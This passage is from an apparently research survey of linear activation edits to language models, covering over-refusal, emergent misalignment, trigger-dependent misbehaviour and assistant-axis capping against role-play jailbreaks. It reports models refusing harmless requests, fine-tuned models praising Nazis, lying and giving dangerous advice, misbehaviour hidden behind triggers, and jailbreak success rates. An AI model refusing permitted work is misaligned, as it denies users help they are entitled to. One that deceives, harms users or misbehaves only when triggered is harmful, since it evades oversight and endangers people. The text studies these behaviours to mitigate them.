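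| Representation | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies | 79.9 / 75.7 / 78.8 | 15.6 / 13.5 / 9.9 | 99.3 / 95.8 / 69.7 |
| RoBERTa, biographies | 79.1 / 76.8 / 77.5 | 19.3 / 10.7 / 9.5 | 97.3 / 81.3 / 65.7 |
| BERT fine-tuned on the task | 85.2 / 85.1 / 83.7 | 13.5 / 12.7 / 9.6 | 98.5 / 97.1 / 65.5 |
| DeepMoji, tweets | 73.9 / 69.6 / 72.9 | 30.2 / 17.6 / 9.2 | 75.7 / 62.3 / 56.5 |

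Nonlinear erasure gave the smallest gap every time but reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Its fairness advantage over INLP varied much more than its advantage in leakage would suggest. In RoBERTa, a related language model, gender was still recoverable 81% of the time after INLP, yet the gap was nearly as small as with nonlinear erasure. In the fine-tuned BERT, INLP barely reduced accuracy and changed little else.

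The method has no guarantee like LEACE's. On GloVe vectors, a new nonlinear classifier still identified a word's gender bias 69.9% of the time, and the gaps of 9 to 10 points in the table are far from equal treatment. The method also needs enough labelled data to train good probes, and it slows the model down because every input has to pass through each probe in turn. Iskander and colleagues edited one vector per text. Editing every token at every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did with two fixed directions, would take far more computation.

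## Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a chat model's refusal of a safe request that resembles an unsafe one. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the example "how do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models they tested, refused to explain how to kill the lights in a room, replying that it would not encourage violence. As with sycophancy, an edit should preserve the good version of the behaviour, such as refusing to help someone kill a person.

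*XSTest* (2023), which introduced a set of safe prompts with unsafe counterparts, attributes these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that models react more to words such as "kill" than to the meaning of the request. Over-refusal makes models less helpful to everyone, but it affects some professions more than others. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that safety-tuned models are especially prone to over-refusal in defensive security work, such as hardening systems and analysing malware.

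### Eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024, researchers found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. The effect is reliable enough that a study of medical errors, described later, uses refusal as a positive control. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* whether one direction also covers refusals unrelated to danger.

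The study used 11 categories of request from four datasets. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two ask for things a language model can't do or treat it as a person, two are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and the last comes from XSTest. For each category, the study computed the difference in means between 32 prompts from that category and 32 harmless ones, in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

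In Gemma-2-9B, the directions form two clusters. One contains the six safety and content-policy directions and the XSTest direction, and the other contains the remaining four. Within the clusters, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine similarity of 0.92, and those for ambiguous and unsupported requests have a similarity of 0.80. Similarities between clusters are mostly lower, such as 0.23 between a general safety direction and the direction for requests that treat the model as human. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Subject matter probably doesn't explain them either, since most subjects occur in several categories.

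Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts that Gemma refused when each of five directions was added.

| Direction (harmful / harmless refused, %) | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
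| Hate speech | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete request | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

For every direction, increasing the strength α made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Refusal of harmful prompts was already near its ceiling at the lowest α, so raising it mostly added over-refusal. At moderate strengths, the last two directions cause much less over-refusal than the others. At α = 100 the directions look nearly identical, partly because differences between them can't be seen when the model refuses everything.

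The first column is also hard to compare with the unedited model. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unedited model would refuse half of each group. The weakest push would then have halved over-refusal, but adding a refusal direction should not reduce it, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

### Why different directions act alike

As with misleading cues, part of the explanation is that directions far from parallel can still share the component that determines whether the model refuses. Their other components can change how it refuses. For example, if the first coordinate of an activation determines whether the model refuses, the second makes it mention that it is only an AI, and the third makes it mention the law, then adding (1, 1, 0) produces as many refusals as adding (1, 0, 1), but with different reasons.

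In Gemma, the reasons given for refusing generally matched the direction used. On 25 harmful prompts per direction, every refusal cited the model's own limits under the "treating the model as human" direction, and safety or ethics under the "unqualified advice" direction. Under the incomplete-request direction, 76% of refusals included a claim not to understand. The match was looser in Llama-3-8B, where the "treating the model as human" direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

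Joad and colleagues looked for the common component among the features learned by sparse autoencoders. For each of 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features (of 16,384) that fire more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They report a core of 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, that appear in all 11 lists. That can't be right, because some pairs of lists in their tables share only 731 to 787 features. The lists still have most of their features in common, although lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The features outside the core are more specialised and respond, for instance, to requests for drawings or exact predictions.

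A shared core can't fully explain why different directions have the same effect, because some of them are almost perpendicular. Two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if the model has two routes to refusal, as in the earlier example where either coordinate triggers the behaviour. After projection removed a safety-derived direction, Gemma still declined 34% to 45% of the requests in the four categories unrelated to safety, which is evidence of separate routes.

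Steering may increase over-refusal along with proper refusal because it raises the log-odds of refusal by a similar amount for harmless and harmful prompts. To first order, adding a vector v with strength α to the activations changes the log-odds z of a refusal by α∇z·v. If this change is about the same for every prompt, the prompts stay in the same order, from most to least likely to be refused, and steering only moves the cut-off. Every direction can then produce the same pairs of refusal and over-refusal rates, though at different values of α. To do better, an edit has to shift harmless prompts by a different amount from harmful ones. Projection can do this because it subtracts more from activations that extend further along the chosen direction.

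### Separating false refusal from proper refusal

Removing false refusals by projection requires a direction specific to them. The direction that Joad and colleagues label "over-refusal" is not specific enough, because they describe building it from XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts, so it mainly contrasts harm with harmlessness. In a separate check, they built a direction by contrasting harmless prompts that had been refused with harmless prompts that hadn't. It was nearly perpendicular to the main refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.10. But a version built from XSTest had a cosine of only 0.15 with that direction, and 0.53 with the main refusal direction. False refusals from different sources apparently don't share one stable direction.

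The main refusal direction may combine signals for harmfulness and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it, and a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can pick up both.

Wang and colleagues handle the overlap explicitly. They compute two differences in means, using 128 prompts of each type. One, scaled to a unit vector r, contrasts harmful prompts with plainly harmless ones. The other, w, contrasts false alarms like the Python question with the same harmless prompts. Projecting out w as it stands did not work. In Llama-2-7B, the share of false alarms that the model answered rose from 14.8% to 100%, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. They therefore make w perpendicular to r with a Gram–Schmidt step,

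w′ = w − (r·w)r,

and project out the result. The model then answered 65.6% of the false alarms and 3.1% of the harmful requests.

A small example shows where both numbers come from. A harmful prompt lies at r = (1, 0), a false alarm at w = (0.8, 0.6) and an ordinary harmless prompt at (0, 0). Projecting out w moves the false alarm to (0, 0), but it also moves the harmful prompt to (0.36, −0.48), cutting its component along r by 64%. The corrected vector w′ points along (0, 1). Projecting it out leaves the harmful prompt in place and moves the false alarm to (0.8, 0), which preserves the component it shares with harmful prompts. If 0.8 is enough to trigger refusal, the model still refuses.

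The main results cover five models. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the edit. The first two columns cover harmless prompts the models should answer, the next two cover harmful requests they should refuse, and MMLU tests academic knowledge.

| Model | OR-Bench-Hard answered | XSTest (hard) answered | JailbreakBench answered | Other harmful answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
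| Gemma-7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 3.1 → 6.1 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 3.0 → 5.0 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 2.0 → 4.0 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 2.3 → 0.8 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

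General ability hardly changed. The largest drop on MMLU was 0.8 points, and on ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, it was 1.1.

The loss in safety is small but probably not zero. Across all five models and both harmful sets, the edited models answered about 47 of 1,140 harmful requests, up from about 34 before editing. Most of the increase comes from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The unedited models reliably refuse most of the harmful test requests, so an edit could weaken refusal somewhat without changing these counts.

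The edit helps less on prompts that differ from those used to build the vector. Wang and colleagues built theirs from wrongly refused prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of especially difficult cases. The average share of prompts answered rose by 26 percentage points on held-out prompts from that collection, by 12 on XSTest, and by 2 on OKTest (from 70% to 72%). Some of this difference reflects how much room each model had to improve, but Llama-2-70B answered only 67% of OKTest before the edit and 66% after it. A vector built from one collection of wrongly refused prompts seems to work only partly on others, as one would expect if false refusals lack a common direction.

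### Where the trade-off returns

Wang and colleagues can recover more harmless answers by subtracting only a fraction λ of the overlap with r. When asked about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, Llama-2-7B refuses at λ = 1, saying that fish deserve respect. At 0.8 it answers with an odd warning about the health of the fish, and at 0.6 it gives ordinary kitchen instructions. But at 0.6 it also begins to design a shop extension that sets prices by customers' ethnicity, a request it refused at λ = 1. As λ fell, compliance with harmful requests stayed low in Llama-2-13B but rose faster in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

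Removing over-refusal completely has had much larger side effects. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about chlorine gas. The model's activations group mainly by task, and the prompts it wrongly refuses sit inside their task's cluster, with a slight displacement that varies by task. The best single direction captures 47% of the set of over-refusal directions, compared with 80% for refusals of harmful requests. The gap is only 4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma-3-4B, so the contrast is well established only for Llama.

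Deleting the general refusal direction reduced Llama's over-refusal from 55% to 25% but also cut its proper refusal from 65% to 20%. An edit fitted to each task reduced over-refusal to zero and proper refusal from 65% to 30%. This edit was much more precise, as Maskey and colleagues say, but the model still lost more than half of its proper refusals. Maskey and colleagues used small samples and ran each test once. They recommend such edits only where a developer already knows the task is benign, as in a translation tool, where the lost refusals would matter less.

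Methods that don't edit directions in the activations also tend to make models answer more unsafe prompts along with more safe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested several such methods, including rephrasing the prompt, on four Llama models. All of them had this effect, though safety fell less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the older models.

More selective edits may work better. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) optimises a vector to keep its intended effect on one set of prompts and match safer behaviour on another, and reports a better trade-off than plain steering or projection. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that steer towards refusal only when the activations indicate a harmful request. This condition makes the combined operation nonlinear and dependent on a detector, which must itself distinguish, for example, killing a process from killing a person. Retraining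 is another option. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) substantially reduced over-refusal, while keeping strong defences, by training on harmless examples that resemble the phrases models had learned to refuse.

On this evidence, a linear edit can reduce over-refusal with little effect on proper refusal, but can't yet eliminate it without weakening proper refusal. Subtracting a general refusal direction mostly makes the model answer more harmful requests along with the harmless ones, and adding it mostly does the reverse. Projecting out a false-refusal vector, after removing its overlap with proper refusal, lets the model answer many harmless requests it would have refused, with little loss of safety. The harmless requests it still refuses are those it represents most like harmful ones, and edits that get it to answer them have so far made it answer more harmful requests too. People also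 disagree about whether a model should refuse some of these requests.

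## Traits acquired in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow task sometimes gives it a general trait that none of the training examples showed. Linear edits have worked better against such traits than against sycophancy or over-refusal, and in some models they remove nearly all of the bad behaviour. These traits are easier to remove because they have no good version to preserve, and because developers can compare the fine-tuned model with the one they started from.

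### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In a control dataset, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models fine-tuned on that dataset behaved normally in the original tests, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. Instead, the assistant's willingness to harm an unsuspecting user apparently spread to other topics. Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

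Researchers measure misalignment by having a second language model grade each answer for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Under this rule, a model that produces only gibberish gives no misaligned answers, so an edit can lower the rate just by making the model incoherent. Rates also depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48, so rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

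### A direction for bad behaviour

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a single direction behind emergent misalignment. They took a misaligned model and computed the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned. Projecting it out of the activations of misaligned models, including some fine-tuned on different data, made them better aligned.

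The transfer suggests that different kinds of bad advice shift a model in the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) supports this, reporting cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions computed separately from different fine-tuned models.

OpenAI researchers tested a similar edit on the company's own GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary that Sun and colleagues used on Markdown. Their search had four steps:

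1. Record how strongly each of 2.1 million dictionary features responds to 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose average response rose most.
3. Add each feature's vector to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
4. Subtract those ten, one at a time, from the misaligned models and measure whether they improve.

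Wang and colleagues needed a nonlinear encoder to find the features, but their edit only adds or subtracts a fixed vector at a middle layer, so it is ordinary steering. The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on the speech of morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. Several others activate on sarcasm. Subtracting the toxic-persona vector suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad advice.

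Wang and colleagues used the strongest edit that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. This limit is reasonable for establishing cause and effect, but 10% would be far too high for a product.

The approach also works outside OpenAI. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied it to four open-weight models. Adding single features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned their rates nearly to the original levels.

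### Persona vectors

Soligo and colleagues needed a model that already misbehaved, whereas the method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 finds a trait's direction, called a persona vector, from a written description alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines the automated procedure. For evil, the model answers questions under system prompts that tell it to be evil and under others that tell it to be kind, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. Chen and colleagues also studied other traits, including hallucination and sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reuses the procedure for evil and sycophancy. Sycophancy here is a standing tendency of the model, whereas the cue experiments studied particular prompts that mislead it.

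Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations along the persona vector for a trait. Subtracting a multiple of that vector afterwards suppresses the trait but also reduces the model's general ability somewhat. Some loss is to be expected because the subtraction also changes activations on prompts where the trait would never have appeared. A large enough subtraction moves those activations outside the range on which the later layers were trained.

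This procedure for finding a trait's direction only works if the model will act out the trait when told to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait for which the procedure yielded no usable direction, although a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model worked. In the same audit, some pairs of trait vectors interfered with each other, which would complicate subtracting several at once.

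### Why subtraction might undo fine-tuning

A simple account of these successes is that fine-tuning shifts the model's activations by roughly the same vector on every prompt. Write h₀(x) for the original model's activation on a prompt x, and h₁(x) for the fine-tuned model's. Then

h₁(x) = h₀(x) + s + ε(x),

where s is the constant shift and ε(x) is whatever change is specific to the prompt. If ε(x) is small, subtracting s nearly restores the original activation.

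Training favours such a shift because every example in the bad-advice data becomes more likely if the assistant is the sort of character who gives bad advice. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and internet argument already represents such characters, and moving towards one lowers the loss on all the examples together. Nothing in the data penalises the same move on questions about history or cookery, so there is no pressure to confine it to medicine. Wang and colleagues give essentially this explanation, but they do not claim that the shift is constant.

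The account also explains why linear edits could be more dependable for fine-tuned traits than for other behaviours. Most linear edits rely on a first-order approximation, which fails when the later layers respond nonlinearly. Subtracting a shift that fine-tuning added needs no such approximation, because it restores the activation that the original model would have produced, and this holds however nonlinear the later layers are. However, fine-tuning usually changes those layers too, so an edit at one layer does not remove what they add.

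Several findings from 2026 support the account at least in part:

- *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding the average change in activations from narrow fine-tuning to a model that has not undergone it makes the model broadly misaligned.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the changes on training prompts with those on unrelated test prompts and found moderate to high similarity. A perfectly constant shift would make them identical.
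- Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. The resulting differences define a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, and the subspaces overlap 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding the shared part to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

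Nadaf's result is the best evidence that the bad character exists before fine-tuning, because the method never uses a misaligned model. It also suggests that the shift can point in more than one direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained on a steered model's outputs learn a shift similar to the steering vector.

Few of these edits subtract s itself. Soligo and colleagues find their direction by comparing bad answers with good ones, and projection sets the activations' component along it to zero instead of restoring its earlier value. Suppose the component is −2 in the original model and fine-tuning raises it to 3. Subtracting the shift of 5 returns it to −2, while projection leaves it at 0, somewhat closer to misalignment than the original value.

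### When the direction comes from other data

Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions are similar only when the training data are similar. They fine-tuned two models, Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on several datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each resulting model. The "aesthetic" datasets train a model to express unpopular tastes, and the "as code" versions rewrite the same content as Python functions.

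| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and medical as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
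| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The most informative case is the rewritten medical data, which contain the same bad advice as the original but produce a direction with a cosine of only 0.46 with the original direction. The difference in means may partly reflect format. For example, models fine-tuned on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which could distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. The code versions also cause less misalignment, so their directions may just be less precise.

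Nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, so low cosines alone would prove little. Li and colleagues also tested how projecting out the directions changes behaviour. Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Projecting out its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, whereas projecting out the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

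The increase could have occurred if moving along the direction makes the model worse but the model's activations normally have a negative component along it. Setting that component to zero would then move the activations in the harmful direction. Subtracting a multiple of the direction would not have this problem. It is unknown whether this happened in Olmo, but the possibility is a good reason to check the sign of the component before deleting it.

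*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low similarity between misalignment directions from different domains, at every layer. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found therefore seems to hold only for datasets that share a format, such as requests for advice. Developers can usually work around this by computing the direction from the model they want to edit, but they can't rely on one precomputed misalignment vector for all future fine-tunes.

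### Several directions, and bad answers that remain

Misalignment covers several behaviours even within one model. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic-persona vector to GPT-4o, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Adding a vector for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training data also activated different mixtures of the ten features. Obviously wrong advice raised the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. An edit that subtracts only the strongest feature may therefore leave other kinds of bad answer.

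*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also supports this. Its experiments produced more misalignment when they kept more dimensions of the fine-tuning shift, though a few dimensions accounted for most of the effect.

Reversing misalignment can be harder than causing it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small artificial tasks in which every answer is clearly either aligned or misaligned. Adding one direction could make an aligned model misaligned, but subtracting it from a misaligned model only partly undid the effects of training.

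Steering a model along a direction for a related trait may correct only the part of the acquired trait that overlaps with it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two methods of steering it towards honesty, using a vector from the original model, reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. The steered models scored 79.4% and 74.6% on MASK, a test of honesty, compared with 56.3% for the original model, so dishonesty can't have been the whole problem.

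Restoring parts of the original model's computation shows how widely the change from fine-tuning can spread. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B and ranked each copy's attention heads by how far they moved the activations along a misalignment direction. The same three heads were among the top five in every copy. As each model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads on the same text.

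| Fine-tuned on | No edit (% misaligned) | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Replacing these heads' outputs with their original ones is not a linear edit, because the replacement values depend on the text. It works better on these heads than any constant vector could, because it restores their original outputs exactly on every prompt. Five of the 576 heads account for most of the misalignment in two of the models, but other parts of the network must produce the rest. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

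Some of the disagreement between papers may come from the fine-tuned models themselves. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but traces much of this effect to differences in the length of the training answers. It also describes the evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment as limited. If good and bad answers differ in length, a direction computed from them would partly represent length.

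### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues produced models that misbehave almost only when the prompt resembles the training data. A shift that is the same on every prompt should instead make a model at least a little worse everywhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

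The effect was larger with insecure code. Mixing in as little as 10% ordinary chat data kept misalignment on the standard questions below 0.4%, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string. After further training on 10,000 good examples, models that had been fine-tuned only on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the same system prompt.

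These experiments changed the training data and didn't test linear edits, but they are relevant to planning one. Suppose fine-tuning adds 4 units along a direction on prompts that look like code and nothing on the rest, and one prompt in ten looks like code. The average shift is 0.4. Subtracting that average everywhere leaves 3.6 units on the code-like prompts, while subtracting 4 everywhere pushes the other prompts 4 units too far. Projecting out the direction works better because it removes whatever component is present. But this requires finding the direction first, and if the model passes the standard questions, those questions produce no bad answers to compute it from.

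Misbehaviour that appears only with a trigger could still come from a shift that is the same on every prompt. A small constant shift might have no visible effect on most prompts but cause misbehaviour on those where the model was already close to it. Wang and colleagues found something like this in GPT-4o, where the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers. If the shift is small and constant, a small subtraction on every prompt would be enough to remove the misbehaviour.

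Li and colleagues also measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The closer the prompts were, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers. With prompts grouped into bins of up to 20, the average rank correlation between distance and the judge's score for evil was −0.73; the relation for single prompts is looser. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The result counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to one evil character on all topics. It doesn't settle whether a fixed vector can undo the damage, because the same shift can affect some prompts more than others, and subtracting it would restore them all.

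### Capping along the assistant axis

An edit that acts only when needed is appealing for traits that appear only on some prompts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in their usual role. Models sometimes drift out of that role during a conversation, particularly when users are in emotional distress or press the model about its own nature. Users can also push them out deliberately by asking them to play a harmful character.

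Lu and colleagues had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The assistant axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average over the roles. Adding a multiple of it made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests, but that is ordinary steering and moves every activation. Their alternative, activation capping, changes an activation only if its component along the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

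h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

If v·h is above τ, the minimum is zero and the edit leaves h unchanged. If v·h is below τ, the edit raises the component to exactly τ, so the "cap" is a floor here.

Capping is closely related to linear edits but is not strictly one of them. It raises components below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. Each half of this rule is affine, and the lower half has the same form as Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit, which moves a component to a fixed value. The whole rule is not affine, because an affine map always sends the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. With τ = 2, components of 0 and 4 become 2 and 4, whose midpoint is 3, but the midpoint of the inputs is 2 and stays at 2. This nonlinearity allows capping to leave ordinary activations unchanged.

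How often the cap takes effect depends on the threshold τ. Lu and colleagues got the best results by setting τ to the 25th percentile of components across all role-play and ordinary answers, which is close to the assistant's own average. A good share of normal answers probably fall below that average, so the cap affects more than extreme cases. They applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

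Capping reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, which may make capping look slightly better than it is. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a 60% reduction.

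*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a small experiment that applied capping only to the tokens Qwen 3 32B wrote. Those tokens stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but the activations on the user's messages barely changed. The model may use the axis to represent the user's character while it reads. If so, capping the user's messages as well, as Lu and colleagues did in their main tests, could distort the model's representation of the user.

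Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks and drifting conversations, but not on models with traits acquired in fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to those models. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual role, not how harmful the new role is. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice in a calm, professional voice might stay at the assistant end of the axis, so the cap would never take effect.

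## Factual and reasoning errors

So far, linear edits have been better at making models withhold doubtful claims than at making them produce correct answers. A model that no longer gives reckless medical advice can still get medical facts wrong. One vector can often counteract refusals or an acquired trait because these shift many answers in the same direction. Wrong answers may have nothing in common except being wrong, and each question needs a different correction.

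### Steering towards truthful answers

The best-known early success is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), whose method goes by the initials ITI. Its test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. ITI edits the outputs of individual attention heads:

1. Run the model on questions with true and false answers, and record each head's output at the last token.
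2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, compute the difference in means between true and false answers, and scale it by how much the head's outputs vary along that direction.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the head's output at every token the model writes.

Inference-Time Intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. The paper also reports a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which arises because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. Researchers therefore grade informativeness too, and often multiply the two scores.

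Gains on the combined score have been smaller. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) reports an edit that beat ITI and raised the combined score by 4 to 10 points in three Llama models. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 to grade the answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat with ITI scored 57.6% for truthfulness but only 27.8% for informativeness. The paper calls the gains over the unedited model modest. *LinEAS* (2025) reports that learned edits raised scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by at most about 5 or 7 points, depending on the scoring rule. Results from different papers are hard to compare, partly because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models that first graded the answers, as *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) points out.

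A more searching test came from Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They applied ITI to 16 of Alpaca's 1,024 heads and confirmed that the heads chosen by probes worked far better than random ones. Then they replaced the difference in means with an edit trained to make true answers more probable than false ones. If o is the combined output of a layer's heads, the trained edit is

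o′ = o + (a·o)b,

where training sets both a and b, and b is zero except at the chosen heads. The strength a·o depends on the input, but the edit is still a fixed linear map. Projection is the special case in which a is a unit vector and b is its opposite.

The trained edit far outperformed ITI and did about as well as the same training with no restriction on which heads it could change. It often did just as well on 16 random heads. A single head was enough in 5 of the 24 cases tested, and none of those five had an accurate probe. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work, and linear edits can work much better than the simple difference in means. However, the training and test questions both came from TruthfulQA, so the edit may have learned the style of its reference answers more than a general tendency to tell the truth.

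### Overthinking in medical questions

Exam questions are a harder test than misconceptions, because the errors are more varied and the model has to reason its way to an answer. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 10,178 MedQA questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking".

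The length condition hardly matters, because over 99% of wrong answers were that long. In practice the label covers occasional mistakes on questions the model usually gets right, whether or not long reasoning caused them. These made up 31% of the wrong answers. Liu divided most of the others into gaps in knowledge and breaks in logic.

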